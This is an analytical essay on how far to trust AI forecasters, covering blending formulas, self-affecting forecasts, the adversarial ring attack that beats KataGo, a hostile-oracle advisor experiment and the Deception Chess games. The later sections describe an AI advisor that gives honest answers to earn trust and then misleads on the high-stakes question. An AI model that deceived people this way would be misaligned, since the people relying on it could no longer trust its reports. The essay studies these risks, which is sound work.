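One commenter accused Alexander of mocking people who distrust AI when it agrees with him, then deciding he knew better when it disagreed. Alexander had already largely conceded this, writing that he rejected the forecasters "the first time they really challenge my worldview". The worry is general, because any question about the 2030s differs somehow from last year's questions, and someone who dislikes a forecast can always find a difference.

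It is reasonable, not arrogant, to refuse to defer to forecasters in a field where nobody has skill. In an earlier Astral Codex Ten discussion about forecasts of extinction, a commenter compared forecasters to stock pickers, who know far more about companies than most people do but whose picks do no better than chance. But if nobody has skill in a field, the person judging the forecasts doesn't either, so this defense gives Alexander no reason to prefer a higher number. He might prefer the estimate from Kokotajlo's group, whose record on AI he considers eerily accurate, but that record is about AI progress, and here the group is estimating the chances of its own plan.

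Refusing to defer only when the forecast is bad news is indefensible as a pattern, even if each refusal is defensible on its own. Suppose a funder gives each of 20 projects a 10% chance of success, while an AI forecaster gives ten of them 20% and the other ten 1.5%. The average estimate is 10% if the funder ignores the forecaster and 10.75% if the funder always defers. But if the funder accepts the encouraging forecasts and keeps the 10% estimate for the other projects, on the grounds that they are out of distribution, the average rises to 15%, well above both the funder's own average and the forecaster's.

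The funder can prevent this by choosing how much weight to give the forecast before seeing it. The weight can depend on anything in the question, such as its horizon, its subject and how close the precedents are, but not on the answer. Under this rule, the forecasts about colds and the treaty would probably have received similar weights. It also helps to imagine the opposite answer. If Alexander would have quoted a forecast of 30% to other donors, he should give some weight to a forecast of 1%.

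The rule needs some exceptions. A funder should be able to reject a forecast because of a factual error, but only after searching just as hard for errors in the forecasts it welcomes. A very strange answer, as with Elga's eggplants, may also be evidence that the question is beyond the forecaster's ability. The funder should write down in advance which answers would count as strange, at both ends of the scale, so that it doesn't use this exception to reject forecasts it merely dislikes.

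Following the rule also creates a problem for Alexander's side. In Plan A, the political will for later reforms comes partly from AI forecasters that voters and politicians trust to predict where policies will lead. Those predictions are long-term, society-wide, and about an unfamiliar world. Someone who rules out relying on AI forecasters for such questions today can rely on them later only if the forecasters first build up a record on questions of that kind.

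### How much weight to give the forecast

Suppose a funder's own estimate for the treaty is 10% and the AI forecast is 1.5%, roughly the middle of the two that Alexander received. Let t be the probability that the AI's skill transfers to this question. If it does, the funder should believe the AI, and if it doesn't, the funder should keep the original estimate. So:

P(treaty) = 0.015t + 0.10(1 − t)

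This gives 7.5% when t is 0.3 and 3.2% when t is 0.8.

The formula makes several assumptions. Both estimates must refer to the same treaty and deadline. The funder must have arrived at the 10% without seeing the AI's answer, and must know nothing important that the AI doesn't. Skill must transfer either completely or not at all. The AI's answer must not change the funder's view of t.

That last assumption may fail here. Suppose t starts at 0.5, and the funder thinks a forecaster whose skill had transferred would give an answer this low 20% of the time. A forecaster whose skill had not transferred might do so 40% of the time, if it gives about 1% to anything without a precedent. By Bayes' rule, t falls to (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.33. The funder can legitimately discount a surprising forecast this way, provided they chose the 20% and the 40% before seeing the answer.

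Now suppose the project is verification research that costs $5 million and is worth $100 million if there is a treaty, and nothing otherwise. The funder should pay if the chance of a treaty is above 5%. The blend equals 5% when t = (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.10 − 0.015), or about 0.59, so the project is worth funding if the chance that the AI's skill transfers is below about 59%.

More generally, if q is the funder's estimate, f the AI's forecast and c the threshold for acting, the decision turns at:

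t = (q − c) ÷ (q − f)

This is between 0 and 1 only when c is between f and q. With a threshold of 12%, t would have to be negative, so the funder should decline however little they trust the AI. With a threshold of 1%, t would have to be greater than 1, so the funder should pay even after deferring completely. A funder whose threshold is not between the two estimates doesn't need to decide how far to trust the AI.

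Some supporters of a treaty appear to be in this position. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten described the view that a treaty is only 1% likely, but that humanity's chances without one are so poor that extra effort still does more good when spent on a treaty than on AI safety research. People who hold this view can accept FutureSearch's forecast and keep working toward a treaty. Alexander could have made the same argument without discussing distributions.

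However, if the money is meant to bring about a treaty, the relevant number is how much it raises the chance of one. A forecast of 1% doesn't measure that, because spending might raise the chance from 0.5% to 1.5% or have no effect.

#### Averaging the odds instead

Another way to blend is to average the logarithms of the odds. With a weight w on the AI's forecast:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = w × log(0.015 ÷ 0.985) + (1 − w) × log(0.10 ÷ 0.90)

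The second formula gives 5.8% when w is 0.3, 5% when w is 0.38, and 2.2% when w is 0.8. With equal weights, the first formula gives 5.75% and the second gives 4.0%, so the choice of formula alone can decide whether the project goes ahead.

The first formula fits a funder who thinks the AI is either reliable here or useless. The second makes more sense if both estimates are imperfect readings of the same evidence, in which case w measures their relative quality and is not a probability. The second formula, which averages log-odds, is also much more sensitive to very low forecasts, so a funder who uses it needs to know about rounding. Suppose FutureSearch's 1% stands for 0.1%, which the apparent rounding would hide. With equal weights, the first blend falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the second falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

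#### Where t could come from

To estimate t, the funder could look for past cases in which a forecaster clearly beat people like the funder in one field and then moved to another, and count how often the advantage survived. If it survived in 6 of 10 cases, a common estimate, which treats every value of t as equally likely at the start, is (6 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 0.58. That is just below the turning point of 0.59, so the funder pays. With 7 of 10, the estimate is 0.67 and the funder declines. Ten cases are very few, and after 6 successes a 90% interval for the true rate runs from 0.35 to 0.80.

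Skill often transfers partly, and then it's better to estimate the weight directly. For each resolved question in the new field, let q be the funder's estimate, f the AI's forecast and o the outcome (1 or 0). The weight that would have given the blend the best Brier score is:

w = Σ(f − q)(o − q) ÷ Σ(f − q)²

A weight near 0 means moving toward the AI's forecasts would not have helped, and a weight near 1 means the funder should have adopted them outright.

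Choosing which past cases count is harder. Skill that carries over from elections to court rulings is encouraging, but both kinds of question resolve quickly, so the funder learns little about whether skill carries over from one-year forecasts to nine-year ones. Two honest people could choose different sets of cases and end up on opposite sides of 0.59, which is another reason to choose the set before asking for the forecast.

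### Two forecasters that agree

The forecasts of 1% and 2.2% may well be wrong in the same way, because AI forecasters are usually general models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added software that guides their research. If so, their agreement adds little evidence, as with Goldman's experts.

Whether the two systems' failures are independent can change the decision. Suppose t is 0.5 for each system. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one had transferable skill would be 0.75, and since both gave about the same answer, the funder would not need to know which. The blend would be 3.6%, and the funder would decline. If the two systems always succeed or fail together, the second forecast adds nothing, so the probability stays at 0.5, the blend is 5.75%, and the funder pays.

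Adding more systems helps surprisingly little. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, then averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent forecasters:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, two forecasters provide as much information as 1.1 independent ones, ten provide as much as 1.2, and no number provides more than 1.25. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since the true correlation between FutureSearch's and Preseen's errors on such questions is unknown.

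In The Transcript Desk's interview, Schwarz gives an example of what may have been a shared error. After the US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable, he used his company's system to build a model of the situation from 33 smaller forecasts. In every scenario, Americans regained access before foreigners, but in reality everyone regained it at the same time. He suspects that the same faulty assumption affected the whole set, though he says he can't rule out bad luck from a single outcome.

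Agreement between AI forecasters does show that an answer isn't a quirk of one system, but they don't always agree. A reader who put the colds question to GPT-5.5 Pro got 18%, more than twice the figure from either specialized forecaster. Alexander hopes that AI forecasters will eventually converge on a shared best method. That might make each of them more accurate, but it would make their agreement an even weaker check.

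A better second source would reason differently. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A faces a bargaining problem. The plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. A funder can assess this argument without trusting anyone's track record. It supports a low estimate but doesn't settle whether that should be 1% or 5%.

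The funder also has reason to keep their own estimate separate. If everyone in a movement adjusts their estimate toward the same AI forecast and reports only the blended number, the movement will appear to contain many independent opinions when it has very few. Members can act on the blended number and still tell one another what they thought before they saw the AI's forecast.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

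A trusted forecast can affect whether the event happens. One reader worried that if everyone took the treaty forecast very seriously, some supporters would leave, making the treaty less likely and leading more supporters to leave.

Suppose the chance of a treaty is 10% if donors support the campaign and 1% if they give up, and that they give up whenever the published forecast is below 5%. Donors would give up after a forecast of 1% and stay after a forecast of 10%, so either forecast would match the true chance once published, and calibration gives no reason to choose either one. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is p(1 − p), or about 0.01 for the 1% forecast and 0.09 for the 10% forecast. A forecaster who wanted the best score would therefore publish the 1% forecast and end the campaign. But that forecast scores better only because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict,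 and choosing between the forecasts means choosing whether the campaign continues.

In other cases no published forecast can be accurate. Another commenter imagined an AI predicting that one country will attack another, and the threatened country deterring the attack by strengthening its defenses. Suppose the defender acts only on a forecast of at least 50%, and that acting cuts the chance of attack from 70% to 10%. Any forecast of at least 50% is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low. A warning that prevents the attack also worsens the forecaster's score.

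*AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the think tank Forethought, says in a footnote that people would have to trust AI forecasters very much before self-affecting forecasts became a serious issue. That seems right for something like the number of colds, which depends on millions of people and on biology. But a campaign that relies on a few donors could collapse even if they were the only people who trusted a forecast that it would fail.

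One remedy is to publish two forecasts, one for the case where donors pay and one for the case where they don't. These must be causal forecasts, because donors may spend most on a treaty when governments are already interested, which would make their spending look more effective than it is. Alexander gives the example of a party that might nominate a socialist for president mainly during an economic crisis, when voters would blame the government anyway. Her chance of winning if nominated could then be high even though another candidate would do better in the same conditions. FutureSearch added causal forecasts after reading a draft of Alexander's essay. They are hard to check because donors will either pay or not, so one of the two forecasts will never resolve.

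### Deciding without a trusted probability

The funder may be unable to settle on any value of t but can still choose well, because they can change the project as well as the probability.

Suppose the funder can spend $1 million now and the other $4 million only if the two governments open talks. Suppose also that no treaty comes without talks, and that half of all talks lead to one. If p is the chance of a treaty, talks open with probability 2p. If the research can always be finished in time, the expected net value in millions of dollars is:

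100p − 1 − 4 × 2p = 92p − 1

This is positive whenever p is above 1.1%, which is below both the AI's 1.5% and the funder's 10%. The funder no longer has to decide which forecast to believe, because most of the spending is conditional.

Waiting lets the funder learn something before committing the rest of the money, but its risks depend on how long the research takes. If Alexander is right that the technology is one or two years away, there may be time to finish it after talks begin. If FutureSearch's estimate of six to eight years is right, the work would have to start long before anyone was negotiating. Alexander also argues for Plan A because he thinks political change happens in crises and favors whoever already has a plausible plan.

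Suppose a staged project has only an even chance of finishing in time, while one with full funding now is certain to. The staged project's net value then falls to 42p − 1. An option's regret is how much worse it is than the best option available at a given p.

| Option | Net value if p is 1.5% | Net value if p is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund in full now | −$3.5 million | $5.0 million | $3.5 million |
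| Fund in stages | −$0.4 million | $3.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $5.0 million |

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing from such a table without assigning probabilities to the columns. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case, which here is to do nothing. It often favors inaction, because such tables rarely record a loss for doing nothing. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is to fund in stages. Staging is also the best choice under the first blending formula for any t from about 0.37 to 0.90, so a funder with only a vague idea of t could reach the same decision.

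The forecasts still matter under these rules, because the columns come from the AI's estimate and the funder's, and a different range could change the answer. Suppose the funder trusted no forecast and allowed any probability from 0% to 50%, the highest possible here because only half of all talks lead to a treaty. Full funding would then have the smallest maximum regret, $5 million compared with $25 million for staging, because the research is so valuable when a treaty is likely.

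The funder can also look for work that is useful whether or not there is a treaty. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to match it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists smaller steps toward this plan, including tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and building the government's expertise in AI. Each might be worth doing even if the chance of a treaty is 1%, and taking them would leave the government better prepared to negotiate if the forecast proved wrong.

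## Chess and Go programs as advisors

Board games provide the best argument for following advice that one does not understand. The strongest chess programs play far better than any person, and even grandmasters often can't say why a program rates one move above another. Yet a player who overrules the program will usually make the position worse. By the same reasoning, perhaps an official should accept an unexplained 8% probability of nuclear war from a forecaster with a superhuman record.

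### The case for following the program

Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, which run from roughly 800 for a novice to 3500 for the best programs. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 300 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.85. A top program is rated about 2,000 points above a decent club player, which gives an expected score of 0.99999, though the formula is only a rough guide for gaps that large. A club player who copies every suggested move plays as well as the program. Each time the player overrules it, a 1500-rated player's move replaces a 3500-rated player's move. The player will sometimes be right to overrule the program, but usually can't tell when.

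*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) reviews how far chess programs have surpassed people. IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Twenty years later the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of the game. In 100 games against Stockfish, a program already far stronger than the best human players, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

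Some chess advice is provably correct. The Nalimov database contains perfect play for every ending with at most six pieces on the board, and some of its moves look bizarre to human experts. A player who rejects them for looking bizarre may give up a certain win. So Elga's eggplant rule, which treats a very strange answer as a sign that the advisor has gone wrong, is a bad one for chess endings.

Go players have learned a similar respect for programs. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, played three games against KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) equates the handicap to a lead of about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. According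 to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), securing territory and avoiding fights won him the third by 11.5. The Chinese report explains that avoiding fights is sensible because when a program starts one, or leaves one of its weak groups undefended, a human opponent can be almost certain that it has a reply ready.

### Where the win probability comes from

Programs like AlphaZero and KataGo estimate the probability of winning from each position, using a neural network and a search that improve each other.

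The network takes a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability of being the one to play. The value is the estimated chance of winning from that position. Before training, both outputs are nearly random.

Before each move, the program searches. It follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not examined, gets the network's value for that position, and averages this into its estimate for every move along the way. Each pass counts as one visit, and a program may make thousands of visits before it moves. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of:

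Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value the search has found after the move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favors moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

The program plays both sides of a game in this way. Training then adjusts the network to bring its policy closer to the moves the search chose and its value closer to the result. In the simplest version, the penalty for a value of v is −log(v) after a win and −log(1 − v) after a loss. The penalty for an estimate of 99% is therefore 0.01 after a win and 4.6 after a loss, so the network can minimize its average penalty only by matching its estimates to the actual frequency of wins. The improved network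 then plays more games against itself, and a full training run can include tens of millions of games.

A win probability is a forecast that resolves when the game ends. To check its calibration, an engineer can collect positions from new games in which the program estimated a 70% chance of winning and count how many of those games it won. Ten thousand such positions, each from a different game, would measure the win rate to within about one percentage point.

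However, the number applies to games the program plays against a copy of itself. A 17-point lead would be all but decisive between two copies of KataGo, but Shin had that lead in every game and still lost one of them. Miller and colleagues make a related point about an imagined advisor that plays perfect chess. Two positions can both be draws with best play, even though one is so simple that a grandmaster would never lose it and the other requires a long series of difficult moves. An advisor that wants to help a person win has to know which positions people find difficult, and it can't learn that from self-play alone. An 8% forecast of nuclear war has the same problem, because it depends on an assumption about how well governments will handle a crisis.

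### What a forecast for 2060 lacks

Board games have six features that make it reasonable to trust a program's estimate without understanding it, and the official's question lacks most of them.

| Feature | Chess or Go | Nuclear war before 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | the same in training and in play | weapons, governments and alliances all change |
| Agreed end state | checkmate, or a count of points | fairly clear, if the question defines a nuclear war |
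| Completed cases | tens of millions of games | no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states |
| Fast feedback | minutes or hours | up to about 35 years |
| Test cases like the training cases | usually | unknown |
| Playing it out | from any position, as often as one likes | only in a simulation |

A forecaster doesn't need all six. Elections and court rulings have no fixed rules like those of chess, and nobody can replay them, yet AI systems forecast them well. Like chess, these questions have many resolved cases, fairly quick feedback, and new cases that resemble the old ones. Goldman's eclipse of 2130 is nearly the reverse, because the wait is very long but the laws of motion are known and don't change, so an astronomer can calculate forward from today.

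There seem to be two grounds for trusting an unexplained number, a long record on similar cases and a calculation from rules known to be right. Chess programs have both, but a forecaster asked about nuclear war in 2060 has little of either.

A chess program searches with the real rules of chess, so it can go wrong only in which moves it examines and how it evaluates the positions it reaches. A forecaster that simulated thousands of possible histories would also depend on its assumptions about how leaders behave and how often warning systems fail. If the assumed rate of false alarms is ten times too low, even a million simulations will all share that error, and their close agreement will make the answer look more certain than it is.

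The hardest feature to check is whether the test cases resemble the training cases. Even in Go, where the whole board is visible, top programs have faced positions unlike those in their training, and nothing in their estimates showed that the positions were unfamiliar.

### Games in which the estimate was wrong

In March 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It lost the fourth game after Lee's 78th move. AlphaGo's policy had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79. Its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and the estimate did not fall sharply until move 87.

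A 70% favorite loses three games in ten, so the defeat alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. AlphaGo's eight-move delay in registering a mistake already on the board is more revealing. The search formula suggests how a program can miss a move like Lee's. After 10,000 visits, an untried move with a P of 1 in 10,000 has a second term of c × 0.0001 × 100, or 0.01c. A move with a P of 50% still has a term that large after receiving 5,000 of those visits. The search may therefore examine the unlikely move only once or twice, or not at all.

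Lee found his move in an ordinary game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. The program played against fixed copies of KataGo, which did not learn from the games, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It could query the network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's weights.

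The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into ending the game by passing when the scoring rules gave the attacker more points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the protected version, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, slowly surrounds the ring, and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting the researchers estimate makes KataGo much stronger than any human. At 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour even on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

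Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied its games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, including when he gave it a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the method against several other leading programs.

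In the games it lost, KataGo left a threatened group undefended, and any human opponent who assumed that it had a reply ready would have been wrong. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the group was captured.

Ordinary scoring would have had trouble detecting this. Suppose a program puts its chance of winning at 99% in every game. It does win 99% of normal games, but one game in a thousand contains a ring, and it wins only 3% of those. Its overall win rate is then 98.9%. By the test used earlier for 1% and 3% events, an engineer would need nearly 70,000 games to distinguish that from 99%, and still couldn't tell from the overall rate which positions were causing the losses.

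### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This worked well against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version with even a small amount of search. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker began winning again with a slightly different ring.

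Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense further, along with two others. For one, they alternated attack and defense for nine rounds, training KataGo against a new attacker each time. For the other, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network, in case KataGo's network design caused the vulnerability. They trained new attackers against every version. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of the work, gives an additional result for the December 2023 network with more search.

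| Program | Defense | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of this training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
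| KataGo, modified by the researchers | nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New transformer program | different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. Learning to resist any one fixed attacker also took little compute. But every defended program still often lost to some variant of the ring attack, though people can easily see and avoid all of these variants. A different attack, in which KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

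Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weakness, so the weakness may go uncorrected. If they are right, playing a position out is a good check only when the opponent is different enough from the program.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid of the two network designs, which Tseng and colleagues consider more robust but still vulnerable. No published attack test has used a KataGo network newer than May 2024, so it is unclear how well the 2025 and 2026 versions would hold up. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but the last row of the table suggests that this alone won't remove the vulnerability. Shin's victories don't settle the matter either, because he had a large handicap and newspaper accounts describe ordinary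 territorial play.

One could reply that nobody is trying to trick a forecaster making predictions about 2060. Ordinary use of KataGo does seem to have been safe, and players were right to follow its advice in normal games. Professionals and enthusiasts relied on it from 2019, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues know of no one who exploited these weaknesses before they did.

An attacker beat KataGo by leading it into positions unlike those in its training. A forecaster could face the same problem without anyone intending it, because the world of the 2050s may be as unfamiliar to a system trained on the past as a large ring of stones was to KataGo. Some people would also gain from tricking a forecaster. A lobbyist who knew which wordings or sources raised its estimates could use them.

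The ring attack is also an exception to the rule that weaker players should not overrule the program. An amateur who has heard of it can see the ring closing and correctly reject KataGo's 99% win estimate. The amateur is justified because they recognize a known type of error in the position, which is much better evidence than a general feeling that the program must be wrong. Alexander had no comparable evidence about AI forecasters when he set aside the forecast of a treaty.

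### An advisor that wants the player to lose

Chess players rightly assume that a chess program is designed to find the best move for whoever is using it. Miller and colleagues proposed removing that assumption to learn how people might handle an AI advisor whose aims they don't know. They call such an advisor an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions.

In one proposed experiment, a player receives advice from an oracle that plays much better than the player or the opponent. A random draw decides whether the oracle's advice is aimed at making the player win or lose. The player knows the odds but not the result, and the odds are bad enough that ignoring all the advice is better than following all of it. The experiment would test whether the player can do better still by following only some of it.

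Training the oracles would take millions of practice games, so at first every participant would be a program. The player would choose a move before seeing the advice, and could then only keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggested, so researchers could see whether the advice had any effect. They could then vary the chance that the oracle was friendly. It would be worse if players stopped listening whenever that chance fell below 40% than if they stopped only below 20%, because it would mean they could make little use of an advisor they were unsure about. Once the oracles were trained, people could take the player's place.

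A hostile oracle must suggest moves that look good to the player but fail several moves later. A friendly oracle can't simply suggest the best move, because that move may look suspicious. Nothing it says can earn the player's trust, because a hostile oracle could say the same thing.

#### When early good advice proves nothing

Miller and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple game. A player opens two doors, one after the other, and an oracle that knows what is behind them suggests a door each time. One door hides a large prize (say $100), another hides a small one (say $10), and the rest hide nothing. If the first suggestion leads to the $100, the player can trust the second suggestion too, because a hostile oracle would never give away $100 to cost the player $10 afterwards.

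The game can also include a trap that costs the player $1,000, but only if it is behind the second door they open. A hostile oracle will then reveal the $100 first, because doing so may persuade the player to walk into the trap. A friendly oracle would do the same, so the good advice, however valuable, is no longer evidence of friendliness.

The general rule is that early good advice proves good intentions only if a hostile advisor would lose more by giving it than it could gain from being trusted later. In terms of Bayes' rule:

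odds of friendly after the record = odds of friendly before × [P(record | friendly) ÷ P(record | hostile)]

If a hostile advisor would deliberately produce the same record as an honest one, the likelihood ratio is 1, so even a thousand correct answers don't change the odds that the advisor is hostile.

A forecaster's record has the same weakness. A hostile system would lose very little by forecasting elections and share prices accurately, and it could then use the trust it earned to mislead people about a catastrophe. This doesn't imply that any particular forecaster is hostile. But several hundred good scores are strong evidence that a system can forecast such questions and much weaker evidence that it will answer honestly when the stakes are highest.

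### Deception Chess

Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, reports an attempt on the forum LessWrong to test, with human players, whether people could safely use advice from AI systems on how to make AI safe if some of those systems might be lying. A weak player receives advice from three stronger players, one who wants the player to win and two who secretly want the player to lose. They discuss each move in a group chat, and the weak player makes the decision.

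In the first game, the player was Alex, rated very roughly 850. The advisors, rated up to about 1550, were Zane, who was honest, and Adam and Aphyer, who were deceivers. The opponent was a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. By the Elo formula, Alex's expected score against it without help would have been about 0.09.

Alex won. The deceivers did some damage, notably on move 17, when Adam suggested a pawn advance that became White's first big mistake. Aphyer had planned to build trust with almost entirely honest advice and betray Alex late in the game, but the opponent played so badly that the game ended before Aphyer had much chance to do so.

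Aphyer's plan to gain trust worked very well. At least once, Alex played a move that only Aphyer had suggested, without asking the others about it. Near the end, Adam admitted that he was a deceiver, which left two candidates for the honest advisor. Alex gave Aphyer a 70% chance of being the honest one, but Aphyer was also a deceiver.

The most important exchange came on move 21, when Zane, the honest advisor, recommended moving the queen to an aggressive square. Aphyer, the deceiver, thought this was the best move, so he made up a worry that the queen might get trapped and persuaded Alex to play something safer. A chess program's analysis after the game showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer had saved Alex from what might have been a losing mistake. Alex trusted Aphyer more as a result.

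On move 30, Zane correctly suggested giving up a pawn to reach an easily winning ending. Everyone found this suspicious, and Alex chose another move. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest advisor should avoid recommending good moves that look bad. That might help the player but would also mean concealing what the advisor believes, which Zane called a risky way to serve someone's interests.

The second game went worse. The player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisors were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com, where the opponent's official rating was 1400. Max sometimes misunderstood the notation and played moves he had not intended, and he worried about running out of time. On move 22 one deceiver, Blake, urged him to capture a rook. The honest advisor, Conor, insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but Max captured it at once, leaving his queen open to capture. The opponent checkmated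 him twelve moves later.

After the game Max said he was sure Blake had been lying. He had not realized there were two deceivers, but when he learned this, he correctly picked the other one with 90% confidence. Knowing whom to trust and making good decisions turned out to be somewhat separate skills, since Alex won while trusting the wrong person and Max lost even though he could identify the liars by the end.

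#### How much two games can show

With one win and one loss, the 95% confidence interval for the player's true success rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The skill gap was also small. Alex's advisors were rated about 700 points above him, while a top program is rated about 2,000 points above a club player. The deceivers were amateurs who misjudged positions themselves, and a much stronger deceiver would presumably not help the player by accident.

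People disagreed about whether Max's confusion spoiled the second game. Zane had not intended the confusion, and one reader argued that a novice who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisors. Another replied that people who ask AI for help with a very hard problem will also be confused about the basics, and that a good advisor should notice the confusion and fix it. The second view seems closer to the official's situation, because an official who doesn't understand exactly what counts as a nuclear war in the forecast has much the same problem as Max.

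Zane later wrote that he organized only two games. Someone suggested replacing all five participants with language models, some of which could consult chess programs. That would allow thousands of games at many skill gaps, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

Giving every advisor a chess program might help the honest one more than the deceivers. The honest advisor can pass on the program's best move, while a deceiver needs a bad move that looks good, and ordinary chess programs don't search for those. A simpler test would leave out deception and give a player suggestions from two programs of unknown strength. The player would try to work out which program was better without playing them against each other. If players can't do that when the programs are rated, say, 2700 and 3300, they have little chance of detecting a program designed to fool them.

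### Judging advice and producing it

Many plans for using very capable AI assume that people find it easier to evaluate good work than to produce it. Alex's experience gives this some support. He mostly judged whether each suggested move would leave him better off than the alternatives, rather than trying to work out who was honest. He recognized many good moves he would never have found himself, and felt he was playing above his usual level.

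The rules of the experiment also helped him. He treated agreement among all three advisors as a strong sign, and since one of them was honest, a unanimous recommendation always included an honest opinion. An official who consults three AI forecasters has no guarantee that any of them is honest.

Even if evaluation is easier, it may not be easy enough. Suppose a player rejects 95% of the suggestions that would lose the game, with an independent chance of catching each. With one such suggestion per game, the player is fairly safe. With ten, the player survives them all only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and with forty, only 13%. Zane also worried that an AI advisor would get many more chances to deceive than Aphyer did and might need only one success. A clever deceiver will also choose the suggestions that the player is worst at judging.

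Players seem less able to evaluate advice as the gap in skill grows. Alex could sometimes follow a line of moves to its result. Max could follow only a move or two, so his advisors fell back on general principles, and Conor had trouble showing why his principles applied and the deceivers' did not. Two AI systems arguing about 2060 in front of an official might have the same trouble. One could point out that deterrence has prevented nuclear war since 1945, and the other that there have been several near misses. Both statements are true, and the official would need to know much more to decide how much each should change the forecast.

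A probability is also harder to evaluate than a chess move, because it doesn't lead to a new position that can be inspected. If an advisor suggests moving a bishop, even a weak player may see from the resulting board that the queen is under attack. If a forecaster answers 8%, the official can examine only the reasons given for it. Some of those may be checkable, such as a count of past false alarms or a claim about how missiles are launched. But the official could confirm them all and still not know whether they justify 8%, 2% or 20%.

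## AI weather models and a warmer climate

Weather forecasting offers the best evidence on whether a machine forecaster's track record carries over to conditions new to it. Two forecasts a day on a standard grid give nearly 180 million scored temperatures over land in a single year at each horizon. These scores are not independent, because neighboring points share the same weather. But the record is still far larger than the official's several hundred questions, and large enough for researchers to examine the rarest cases separately.

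### How AI weather models learn

A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. Instead of solving these equations, an AI model learns from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather from old observations and a physics-based model. Most AI models train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using the years from 1979 to about 2018. The AI model learns to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead. It forecasts ten days ahead in 40 or 20 steps, using each prediction as the input for the next.

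Early models gave a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error, which pushes them toward the average of the possible futures. If a storm could pass north or south of a city, the average is a weak storm spread over both paths. Newer models produce an ensemble of several dozen possible futures and estimate an event's probability as the share of those futures in which it happens.

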